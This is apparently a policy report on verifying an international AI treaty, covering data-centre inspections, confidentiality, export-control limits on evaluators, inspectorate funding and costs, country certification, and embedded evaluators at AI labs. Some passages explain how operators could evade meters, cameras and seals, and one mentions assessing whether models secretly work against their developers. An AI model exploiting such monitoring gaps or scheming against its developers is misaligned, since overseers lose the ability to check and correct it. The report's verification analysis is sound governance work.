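A comparable gap in AI inspections would be even harder to repair. After a year without visits, inspectors might find that an operator had moved its chips, trained a forbidden model and copied it to another country. Recounting the chips would not undo the training or retrieve the copy. An AI treaty could at least set out in advance what happens after an attack. For example, it could require the host to account for its chips within a month and to propose a neutral place where inspectors could examine the surviving ones.

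### Whose secrets are in a data centre?

Governments would probably be willing to say where their data centres are. Baker points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Getting governments to disclose what is inside their data centres would be harder.

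In the invented data centre, the cloud company wants to keep its layout and the size of its customers secret. The hospital stores patient records on the machines, and privacy law may forbid the cloud company to show them to anyone. If the hospital holds the encryption keys, the company may be unable to read the records itself. National law would have to give inspectors a right to check the hardware without opening the hospital's files, and cloud contracts would have to tell customers that inspectors might do so.

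The AI developer's main concern is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Inspectors should therefore bring no phones or storage devices into an AI data centre, and guards should search the inspectors as they leave. The guards should also search the host's staff, so that a thief inside the company cannot blame the inspectors.

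A defence ministry may not want foreign inspectors in its data halls. Nuclear agreements partly accommodate such objections by letting a state withdraw material from safeguards for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine reactors. A similar exemption could make a limit on AI training ineffective. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a two-megawatt hall could hold about 1,500 H100s. By the estimates of Scher and colleagues, these would reach the draft treaty's upper limit on training in about eight days.

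Inspectors could stay out of the hall and limit its external network connections, but 1,500 chips in one room can exchange data without an outside cable. The ministry would have to let somebody check the connections inside, perhaps before it moved in and again whenever it changed the equipment. Otherwise, the parties to the treaty would have to accept that any military hall could be a training site.

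### Covers, random samples and yes-or-no answers

New START inspectors faced a similar problem because they had to count the nuclear warheads on a missile without learning how they were built. The inspectors chose a missile at the base, and the host's crew opened its front section and placed covers over the warheads. The inspectors could then count the covered objects but not see their design. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

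The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ways to protect confidential information during inspections that would suit a data centre. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. It may also restrict chemical analysis to the substances that the Convention controls. OPCW inspectors can use software that recognises only relevant chemicals, so the result shows whether a nerve agent is present without revealing the plant's other chemicals.

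At the invented data centre, staff could turn off the screens and cover the labels that identify customers. The inspectors would then draw 60 chips at random from the declared list and put temporary seals on the servers that contain them. The seals would prevent anyone from swapping the chips while the cloud company moved its customers' work to other machines. Staff would remove the storage drives in front of the inspectors, who would then open the servers and check the chips. If each server held eight chips, the inspectors would open at most 60 of the site's 2,500 servers, or 2.4%.

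Analysis on site could protect the developer's secrets in the same way. A computer inside the building could compare power and network readings with the approved pattern and show only "match" or "no match", so the readings would never leave the building. But an inspector would learn very little from "no match", and the operator will probably blame a faulty sensor. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to respond, for example by repeating the test with a second device and then having one named expert look more closely.

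These precedents are least useful for reading training code. A cover can hide a warhead's design from someone who only needs to count warheads, but an inspector looking for a forbidden training method has to see the method. The developer could insist on a room without network connections, a ban on notes and a short list of approved readers, though those readers would still remember some of the code.

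Baker considers the hardware problem manageable if engineers first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing private data. Users might still worry about inspectors near sensitive machines, but governments accepted that risk in nuclear inspections. No operator has yet tried these procedures under a treaty, so a few voluntary trial visits would be a cheap way to find out how much customers object and how long it takes to move their work.

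### When the evaluators' access depends on Washington

A government can also keep foreign experts away from a model without closing any building. The United States did this twice in 2026.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, including foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way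 to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

A rule this broad would also have stopped inspectors, though that was not Washington's aim. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had previously advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. If the department can require a licence for remote access, it could probably also require one before an Indian or Kenyan inspector tests a model in an American data centre. A customer challenged the order in court, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal powers.

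On 26 June, while the order was still in force, the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A treaty could require a standing exemption of this kind for every designated inspector. The host government would already have approved the inspectors by name, so nobody would have to guess their nationality.

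In September the US government restricted foreign evaluators more directly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

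This was a request, not a legal order, and the institute did not lose all access. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and British ministers never confirmed a wider loss. But the companies had good reason to take a request seriously after what happened in June. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that lists of early users would need government approval, although a White House official called the companies' participation voluntary.

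The US government reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph article summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He cautioned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

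The interruption lasted only a few weeks, but companies release models so often that a few weeks matter. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three new models between them on 22 September alone. An evaluator who gets access in October can still find faults in a model released in September, but too late to warn anyone before the public starts using it.

Unlike the British institute, an international inspectorate could have a treaty right of access. The treaty could forbid members from using export controls, visas or private requests to companies to keep designated inspectors out, and require them to report any emergency restriction to the governing board within a day. A powerful government could still break these rules, as Iran's case shows, but it would have to explain why to the other members.

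## Who would pay, and what happens when large members pay late?

A government can obstruct an inspectorate without refusing entry to its inspectors. If it pays its dues late, the organisation will have to postpone visits and leave jobs empty. The IAEA and the OPCW both ran short of cash in 2026, and in both cases the largest contributors had not paid in full.

### Dues, gifts and frozen budgets

Most international organisations are funded mainly by assessed contributions, the annual payments that members owe. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* describes these as a legal obligation that a country accepts when it joins, and as the regular income that pays for staff and core work. The IAEA sets each member's share by adapting the UN's scale, which depends largely on the size of each economy. Payment is due within 30 days of the agency's request or on 1 January, whichever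 is later. If everyone pays on time, the Director General knows the year's income in advance and can safely offer staff three-year contracts.

Voluntary contributions are much less suitable for funding permanent jobs. Donors usually pay for a particular project and can stop when it ends, so managers tend to staff it with consultants, borrowed experts or people on short contracts. Voluntary money made up 34.7% of the IAEA's revenue in 2025, according to a statement by the Group of 77 developing countries and China (2026). It had fallen by 5.1% in a year. The agency's nuclear security work depends mostly on donors. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots it €7.3 million of regular money in 2026 and lists another €43 million of work that needs voluntary funding.

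Donors also get a say in what the organisation does. An AI inspectorate would probably find several governments willing to pay for a chip laboratory, but far fewer willing to pay for auditors who might visit their own companies.

Members can also limit the regular budget, either by letting it rise only with inflation (zero real growth) or by not letting it rise at all (zero nominal growth). *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026) traces both policies to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large, mostly Western contributors that began pressing for zero real growth across the UN system in the 1980s. The IAEA's secretariat proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, but members agreed only to zero nominal growth. By the agency's own formula for rising costs, that took away 3.8% a year, or €51 million over the two years.

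Salaries and benefits take 74% of the IAEA's operating budget, so a budget freeze soon affects hiring. If pay rose by 3% a year during a ten-year freeze, the budget would support about a quarter fewer people by the end. An inspectorate with 320 inspectors would shrink to about 240, probably while the number of data centres grew. The OPCW's then Director-General told members in 2021 that a decade of lost purchasing power had made it impossible to maintain the organisation's programmes under zero nominal growth, according to The Trench's *OPCW*.

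Long careers also create costs that fall due decades later. At the end of 2023, the IAEA owed an estimated €409 million in future health insurance for former staff, nearly a year's regular budget, and had set nothing aside for it. It has since begun to cut these costs. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), member governments hoped the cuts would not make it harder to recruit and keep staff. A new inspectorate could avoid an unfunded debt like this by setting money aside for each employee from the first day, but its early budgets would look more expensive.

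### The IAEA runs short

Carlson and Tilemann put the combined American and Chinese share of the IAEA's budget at 45% and give a figure of about $250 million, but do not make clear whether this is the share or the total. A summary attached to their article in The Korea Times, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, wrongly gives $250 million as the whole budget. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) puts members' dues for 2026 at about €439 million. Forty-five per cent of that is €198 million, or roughly $215–230 million at recent exchange rates. The $250 million is therefore the two countries' share, generously rounded up, and the total is nearer $500 million.

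The 45% figure looks right. The United States has a base rate of 25%, and China's 20% UN rate becomes about 19% after the IAEA's adjustment, which makes about 44% together. Thirty-two members pay somewhat more than their base rates towards safeguards, which could account for the remaining percentage point.

The latest shortage built up over several months. In November 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that late payments had caused a "serious liquidity situation". By May 2026 members owed €124.2 million, an increase the European Union called unprecedented in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). In June Grossi said that the agency could fund its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some with the largest assessments, had not paid, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).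 Carlson and Tilemann add that Grossi warned that the agency might be unable to meet its legal obligations, which include inspections under safeguards agreements.

The agency did not close in August. Its inspectors visited Bushehr in September, so it must have received some money or put off paying some bills. But Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as ongoing that month.

The agency had also run short in September 2023, by about €220 million, with the United States and China the biggest debtors, according to draft documents reported by The Japan Times (2023). Grossi said it was hard to plan without knowing whether there would be money for salaries in a month, World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Members responded, and the agency had enough cash throughout 2024.

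The effect on staffing is harder to measure. The agency had 199 vacant professional posts in June 2025, before the worst of the shortage, and it attributed them partly to a tight budget. Some were surely vacant for ordinary reasons, such as a retirement.

A cash reserve would help, but the secretariat has proposed raising its working capital fund to only a twelfth of the regular budget, enough for one month. The United States and China together contribute more than five months' worth of the budget. Members lose their vote only when they are more than two years in arrears, so a large contributor can pay late enough to cause a crisis every summer without losing its vote on the budget in the autumn.

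### The OPCW pauses its operations

The OPCW's position in late 2026 was worse. On 23 November its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, according to Reuters's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported that she had asked every division to pause its operational activities from 1 December while managers reviewed the 2027 plans. Planned operations would stop from 1 January if the arrears did not arrive very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

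The United States owes most of the missing money. By October it had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for 2026, the weapons expert Greg Koblentz told Reuters, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). That leaves €13.6 million unpaid, about two-thirds of the roughly €20 million shortfall, so other members must owe the rest. The watchdog had already spent its €8 million reserve.

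The work at risk includes the destruction of chemical weapons in Syria. Since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have found large quantities of lethal weapons that the old government never declared. El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026) reports that Germany and Spain gave €1.4 million and €350,000 in November, but to trust funds for purposes such as the Syrian missions and training. That money cannot cover the shortfall in the general budget. A mission to Syria still needs headquarters staff to plan it and a laboratory to support it, and Dallafior's pause covers deployments there even though donors pay part of the cost.

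### Pressure, or slow budgeting?

A government may pay late to influence an organisation, or because its finance ministry pays in instalments or its parliament has not yet passed a budget. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays at the IAEA "bullying behaviour", but do not show what either government intended.

Accounts from another UN body, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), help to distinguish the two explanations. FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) shows that by 31 August 2026 neither Britain nor the United States had paid any of that year's dues. A year-end edition, FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025), shows that Britain had paid in full by the end of 2025, so it probably just pays late in the year. China had also paid in full by the end of 2025, and by August 2026 it had paid well over half of its new bill.

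By contrast, the United States ended 2025 owing the FAO its whole bill for that year and part of earlier ones, even though it had sent some money during the year. It then paid nothing for eight months, and by August it owed about 2.3 years of dues. The debt keeps growing from one year to the next, so it can't be explained by a slow budget process, which might delay a payment from January to December.

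There is direct evidence that some UN members withhold dues deliberately. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to members that some decisions not to pay had been "formally announced", without naming anyone, according to Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse* (2026). The Trump administration had until then refused to pay anything towards the regular budget, and that month the president ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026) reported. The US ambassador later promised a first payment while pressing the UN to continue its reforms. The problem predates the Trump administration's current policy, as the Biden administration left office with half a year's dues unpaid, according to the same newspaper.

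China again looks more like a slow payer. It owed the UN about $430 million in July 2026, and the UN's controller said China usually paid in instalments, according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026).

The American motive is less certain for the two inspectorates. Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026) reports that the State Department, when asked about the OPCW, declined to discuss specific payments and said it valued both the organisation's mission and efficient use of its budget. Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) notes that the department itself had identified two such agencies as directly advancing US national security. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reported that Grossi said in August he did not find it "illogical" for Washington to withhold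 money from a UN it disliked, although dues were an obligation. He was then a candidate to lead the UN, so he had good reason to sound sympathetic.

The evidence suggests that the United States is deliberately withholding money from the UN as a whole. The same policy probably affects the inspectorates, but there is no evidence that Washington wants to change a particular inspection or finding. For an AI inspectorate, the reason for a late payment might matter less than it seems, because a director who needs a large payment in August will hesitate to publish an awkward report about the payer in July.

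### What would 160 inspectors cost?

The budget below is a rough estimate for the organisation in the earlier example, which sends teams of four to 200 data centres every quarter and has 160 inspectors who each spend 100 days a year in the field. It uses the IAEA's ratio of 2.2 other staff to each inspector and assumes that 50 of the inspectors are machine-learning researchers who each earn $96,000 more than the UN scale. The costs of each trip, the equipment and the head office are guesses.

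| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 160 at $200,000, including pensions, insurance and family allowances | $32 million |
| Analysts, technicians and other staff | 350 at $150,000 | $52.5 million |
| Extra pay for researchers | 50 at $96,000 | $4.8 million |
| Travel | 3,200 individual trips at $5,000 | $16 million |
| Cameras, seals and sensors | 200 sites at $100,000 | $20 million |
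| Laboratory and test computers | $10 million for the laboratory, $10 million for 1,000 H100s and their electricity | $20 million |
| Head office | 30% on top, for buildings, lawyers, finance, security and board meetings | $43.6 million |
| Total | | about $190 million |

The IAEA's figures offer a partial check on the table's estimate of $145 million, which excludes the head office. The agency hopes to spend €223.7 million on verification in 2026, including voluntary contributions it has yet to raise. That is about €810,000 for each of its 275 regular inspectors. At the same rate, 160 inspectors would cost €130 million, or $143 million at $1.10 to the euro. The close match is partly luck, but the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

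If inspectors spent only 50 days each in the field, as the IAEA's do, the organisation would need 320 of them and about $305 million a year. Approving 10,000 training runs would take another 300 researchers, whose pay alone would add nearly $90 million.

The inspectorate would cost $190 million a year, about twice as much as the OPCW and about two-fifths of the IAEA's regular budget of €442 million. That is small compared with what AI companies spend. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, it would buy some 6,000 chips, about as many as inspectors found undeclared in the first example. The chips for a single site with 100,000 H100s would cost $3.1 billion, enough to run the inspectorate for 16 years. If the 5,000 technical researchers at the top companies were all paid at the middle of the companies' European range, their base pay would total nearly nine times the inspectorate's budget.

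Governments could easily afford the budget, but a missed payment would still do serious damage. If the United States and China together owed 45%, as they do at the IAEA, their share would be about $85 million. If neither paid for a year, the remaining $105 million would cover the department's $89 million in salaries and leave about $16 million, just enough for travel, with nothing for cameras, computers, rent or lawyers. In practice, the director would cancel most of the visits but keep paying the inspectors.

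### A fee on data centres or chips

The inspectorate could charge the industry instead of governments. If the 200 sites held 20,000 chips each, a fee of about $48 per chip per year, roughly 0.15% of the price of an H100, would cover the whole budget. A one-time fee of $190 on each chip purchase would raise the same amount if operators replaced their chips every four years.

Few plants make cutting-edge AI chips, so collecting the fee at the factory would be fairly simple. The organisation could refuse to register a chip until someone had paid the fee on it, and an unregistered chip would itself be a violation.

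An organisation funded by a fee on chips would earn more when the industry grew, so it might hesitate to recommend a halt to new data centres that would also halt its income. The best solution is for the board to set the budget first, then adjust the fee to raise that amount and put any surplus into a reserve. The staff would then gain nothing from extra chips. The organisation would still depend on governments, because every country that collects the fee needs a law to do so. Taiwan would collect much of the money but have no vote on how to spend it.

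### Charges for inspected companies

Companies could instead pay for their own inspections, at nearly $240,000 per visit if the budget is spread over 800 visits a year. This arrangement has small precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention made states pay for the inspections that verified the destruction of their own stockpiles, and the IAEA expects to recover about €1.5 million in 2026 under safeguards agreements, around 0.3% of its regular income. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and trademarks, earns most of its income from fees, but those fees come from customers who want its services.

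An inspector whose salary comes from the inspected company may be reluctant to upset it. Financial auditors face this problem because their clients choose them and can replace them, but an AI company could not choose or replace its inspectors. The treaty could set a fixed annual charge based on how many chips the company has, put all the money into one fund, and suspend the company's permission to run its chips if it did not pay. The company would then pay the same amount whether the report was good or bad. The charge should be annual because a fee per visit would give the inspectorate a reason to make unnecessary visits and the company a reason to complain about each one.

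A few very large companies would still supply most of the income. If one of them challenged the charge in court, its payment for the year might be delayed for some time.

### An endowment

An endowment would free the organisation from relying on yearly payments. To draw $190 million a year at 4%, it would need about $4.75 billion. Governments rarely give that much to an institution they might later regret funding, so the most likely donors are AI companies, their founders and foundations that grew rich from AI shares. These donors would want some influence over the organisation, and they would have the most when its founders were writing the rules.

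Irrevocable gifts would deal with part of this, especially if no donor could give more than, say, 5% or attach conditions. The fund would also have to avoid shares in AI developers and chip makers, for the same reason that inspectors would, so it could not invest in an ordinary fund that tracks the whole stock market.

An endowment would also take away one of the few ways members can correct a badly run organisation, which is to cut its budget. They could keep control through the board, which would still appoint the director and approve the spending. A smaller endowment might be the better compromise. About $2.2 billion would cover the department's salaries permanently, while members continued to pay for travel and equipment. A member that paid late could then delay visits but could not force the organisation to dismiss its inspectors.

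### Payment in advance

The cheapest protection is to make members pay earlier. Each could deposit a year's dues when it joined and then pay its annual bill as usual. If a member stopped paying, the organisation would draw on that member's deposit and have a year to find other money or cut spending in an orderly way. For the invented treaty, the deposits would total $190 million, compared with about $16 million for a one-month reserve.

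A deposit only delays deliberate pressure, because a government willing to withhold money for three years would still get its way. Legislatures that approve spending one year at a time may also object to paying for two years at once. But a deposit works very well against delays caused by slow budgeting. It also makes deliberate pressure easier to see, since a member that has let its whole deposit run out can hardly blame delays at its finance ministry. The treaty could also suspend a member's vote when its deposit runs out, instead of waiting until it is more than two years in arrears.

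Members would have to let the organisation keep unspent funds. The UN long had to return such funds to its members, even when it was short of cash because some of them had not paid. Guterres called this a "Kafkaesque cycle", and the General Assembly changed the rule in June 2026 for a four-year trial.

Founders could also reduce the organisation's dependence on any one country by capping each member's share of the budget. With a 10% cap, the United States and China would together supply 20% of the budget instead of 45%, and everyone else's dues would rise by about 45%, or $47 million a year in total in the example. Many members would resent subsidising the two richest AI powers, though some might consider it a fair price for ensuring that neither could halt inspections by missing a payment.

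Whatever funding arrangement the founders choose, they need some of the money before the treaty takes effect. Recruiting and training an inspector can take well over a year, and a good candidate is unlikely to leave a secure job for an organisation that is still waiting for its first dues.

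## Could the work be done with fewer international inspectors?

An international inspectorate competes with AI companies for staff and may wait months for its members' dues, so it has good reason to consider sharing its work. National regulators, private evaluators, sensors and AI tools could each do part of it. Some of these would reduce the need for scarce specialists, while others would mostly change who employs them.

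### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026), a specialist in international governance at Oxford, proposed a standards body that would send no inspectors into companies. Its member countries would agree on safety standards for AI and write them into national law. The body would certify the countries that met the standards and name those that did not, which is called jurisdictional certification. The standards might, for example, require companies to accept outside testing, and allow AI systems to develop their own successors only under strict supervision.

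The penalty for failing would be a loss of trade. Members could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and could stop selling those countries chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the plan and suggests certifying a country only after it has written the trade restrictions into its own law, so a government that spared a friendly country would risk its own certificate.

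Trager would model an AI body on the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping and, above all, on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration, not a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. Banks often stop doing business in countries on its blacklist, because mishandling a risky customer can cost them billions in fines. Trager thinks governments could set up an AI body of this kind within months.

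The financial-crime specialist Shlomit Wagman made a similar case in Fortune (2026), arguing that nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities, whereas private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure across the world, much as banks operate. The comparison is weaker for a developer that secretly trains a model in its own data centre. A money transfer leaves a record at two banks, and either record can expose the other bank, but this developer has no counterparty whose records could expose it.

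A FATF review usually needs a team of only five or six officials, lent by other members' finance ministries, regulators and police forces and supported by FATF's secretariat. The country under review first sends a written account of its laws, with statistics on investigations, prosecutions and fines. The team compares the laws with FATF's 40 recommendations, then spends about two weeks in the country questioning ministries, supervisors, prosecutors and some banks. It grades the laws and, separately, how well they work in practice. The country comments on the team's draft report, the members debate it, and FATF publishes the result. A country with serious weaknesses gets time to fix them before it risks being put on the "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. The whole process takes more than a year.

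Suppose 50 countries had enough AI computing to matter, each was reviewed every five years, and each review took six assessors 60 working days. That makes 10 reviews and 3,600 working days a year, enough work for 18 full-time people. Five years is far too long a gap for AI, but even yearly reviews would take only 90 people. Most of them could be lawyers and former regulators. If each team included one machine-learning researcher to judge whether the national regulator's tests were any good, about 15 of the 90 would be researchers.

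Trager points out that laws are public, so inspectors don't have to visit California to find out whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents. But a country can have good laws and enforce them poorly, so FATF grades the two separately. In 2022 FATF reported that about three-quarters of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and rules, twice the share of a decade earlier, but that many were still poor at using them.

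Powerful countries can also ignore a bad grade. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies. In January 2021 Congress passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF never put the United States on either of its lists. A similar AI body would find it even harder to punish a country with about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance, since members that stopped trading with that country would lose most of their supply.

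Even an experienced regulator may trust a company too much. The US aviation regulator left much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Assessors of an AI regulator would therefore have to examine what it does as well as what the law says. They could ask how many models the regulator tested last year, how many releases it delayed, and how many of its staff can read training code. Trager would add data from cloud companies and information that developers share directly. Both would help if they were accurate, but checking them would require some of the inspections that the plan is meant to avoid.

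If the international body hired fewer researchers, national regulators would have to hire more. Trager and colleagues see this as an advantage because a company's secrets would stay in its own country. They suggest that the international body offer to monitor companies for countries without enough specialists. A dozen small countries that couldn't each recruit a good team could then share one.

Certification suits rules that governments want to enforce and companies might neglect, such as testing before release or incident reporting. It is much less suited to a limit on training agreed between the United States and China, because each government would suspect the other of helping developers evade the limit. Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI at the moment, and proposes certification as something governments could do in the meantime. As an interim measure it looks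 like a good investment, since 90 reviewers would cost far less than several hundred inspectors, but it would not give the United States and China a way to check each other.

### Cameras and meters in place of visits

Remote monitoring would reduce the number of specialists needed by less than certification would, but it would avoid many more flights. Cameras, door seals, electricity meters and devices that measure network traffic are ordinary products that an inspectorate could install now. Reliable seals for individual chips, and chips that securely report their own activity, still need development.

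The equipment available today mostly detects changes, such as the removal of chips or a new cable between two groups of servers. It is much weaker at detecting a forbidden training run on chips that never move. At a site that draws 130 megawatts, a power meter with a 1% error could miss 1.3 megawatts, enough to run 1,000 H100s. Those chips would reach the draft treaty's upper limit on training in about 12 days. Separate meters for each hall would reduce the uncertainty, but people would have to install and calibrate them.

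Remote monitoring therefore still needs staff. Suppose two technicians visit each of 200 sites twice a year, for two days each time, to clean lenses, replace seals and test the meters. That takes 1,600 field days a year. If each site also produced one unexplained alarm a month, and one alarm in ten needed a two-day visit by two people, the alarms would add 960 field days. If each person worked 50 field days a year, the organisation would need about 51 travelling staff, compared with 320 for the quarterly visits in the earlier example. Most of the 51 could be technicians. If software picked out ten minutes of footage per site per day for a person to review, seven reviewers at headquarters could watch all of it.

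These figures depend heavily on the number of false alarms. If every alarm needed a visit, those visits alone would take 9,600 field days and 192 people. The inspectorate would then be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive, which an operator could exploit.

A host can also switch the equipment off. Iran began withholding recordings from some of the IAEA's cameras in February 2021 and removed 27 cameras in June 2022. The agency could not reconstruct the activity it had missed. An AI treaty could discourage this by applying the draft treaty's rule that an operator must shut down any chips whose use the secretariat cannot verify. A cloud company would then lose money for every hour a camera was off, so it would keep the cameras working. The rule would do little against a government willing to accept the losses, but it would at least make the refusal obvious within hours.

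Changing the chips is another way to reduce monitoring. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by researchers, outlines a "hardwired pause" in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models. They would make only chips for running approved models, in some cases with the model built into the circuit. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, supplies the most advanced chip-printing machines, so governments would have few factories and suppliers to watch. Inspectors would need to read less training code as operators replaced their old chips.

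The group concedes that it may be impossible to detect a small model being trained on a single computer. It argues that going well beyond today's frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide. Detecting only training on that scale is a much looser target than the draft treaty's, and much easier to monitor. But the plan requires governments to agree to stop training new frontier models, and the inspectorate would have to track millions of old chips until they wore out.

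### Private evaluators with a desk inside the company

An inspectorate could also license private organisations to examine AI companies on its behalf. The heads of two leading developers proposed American versions of this in the summer of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a system like aviation regulation, with compulsory outside testing of large models and legal power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers.

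So far, evaluators have entered the companies only by invitation. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had become embedded assessors. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, privileged legal advice or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

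A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Each agreement covers a narrower subject, as the table shows.

| Assessor and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
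| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; agreed models and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Agreed access, narrower than METR had proposed | Independent, with possible redactions and delays |
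| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers | Independent, with possible redactions and delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Faults that appear during training | "Deep access", without a public definition | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Neither company can suppress a finding merely because it is embarrassing. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI rules this out, but it lets OpenAI withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These exceptions are broad, because a record of a failed safety test may well contain intellectual property, and OpenAI decides what to hand over.

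The rules on talking to staff differ more. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. At OpenAI, Apollo can suggest people to interview, but the company chooses them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These conditions would probably discourage an engineer who wanted to reveal a violation.

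Critics also noticed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in the same radio report that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company also often approves each member of the assessors' teams. A state can likewise reject an international inspector, but it cannot choose the organisation that sends them.

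### What an outside assessor has already found

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows that such access can be both useful and frustrating. Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

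The assessors were willing to contradict their host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the assessors also found that the company's public report understated the acceleration in AI development.

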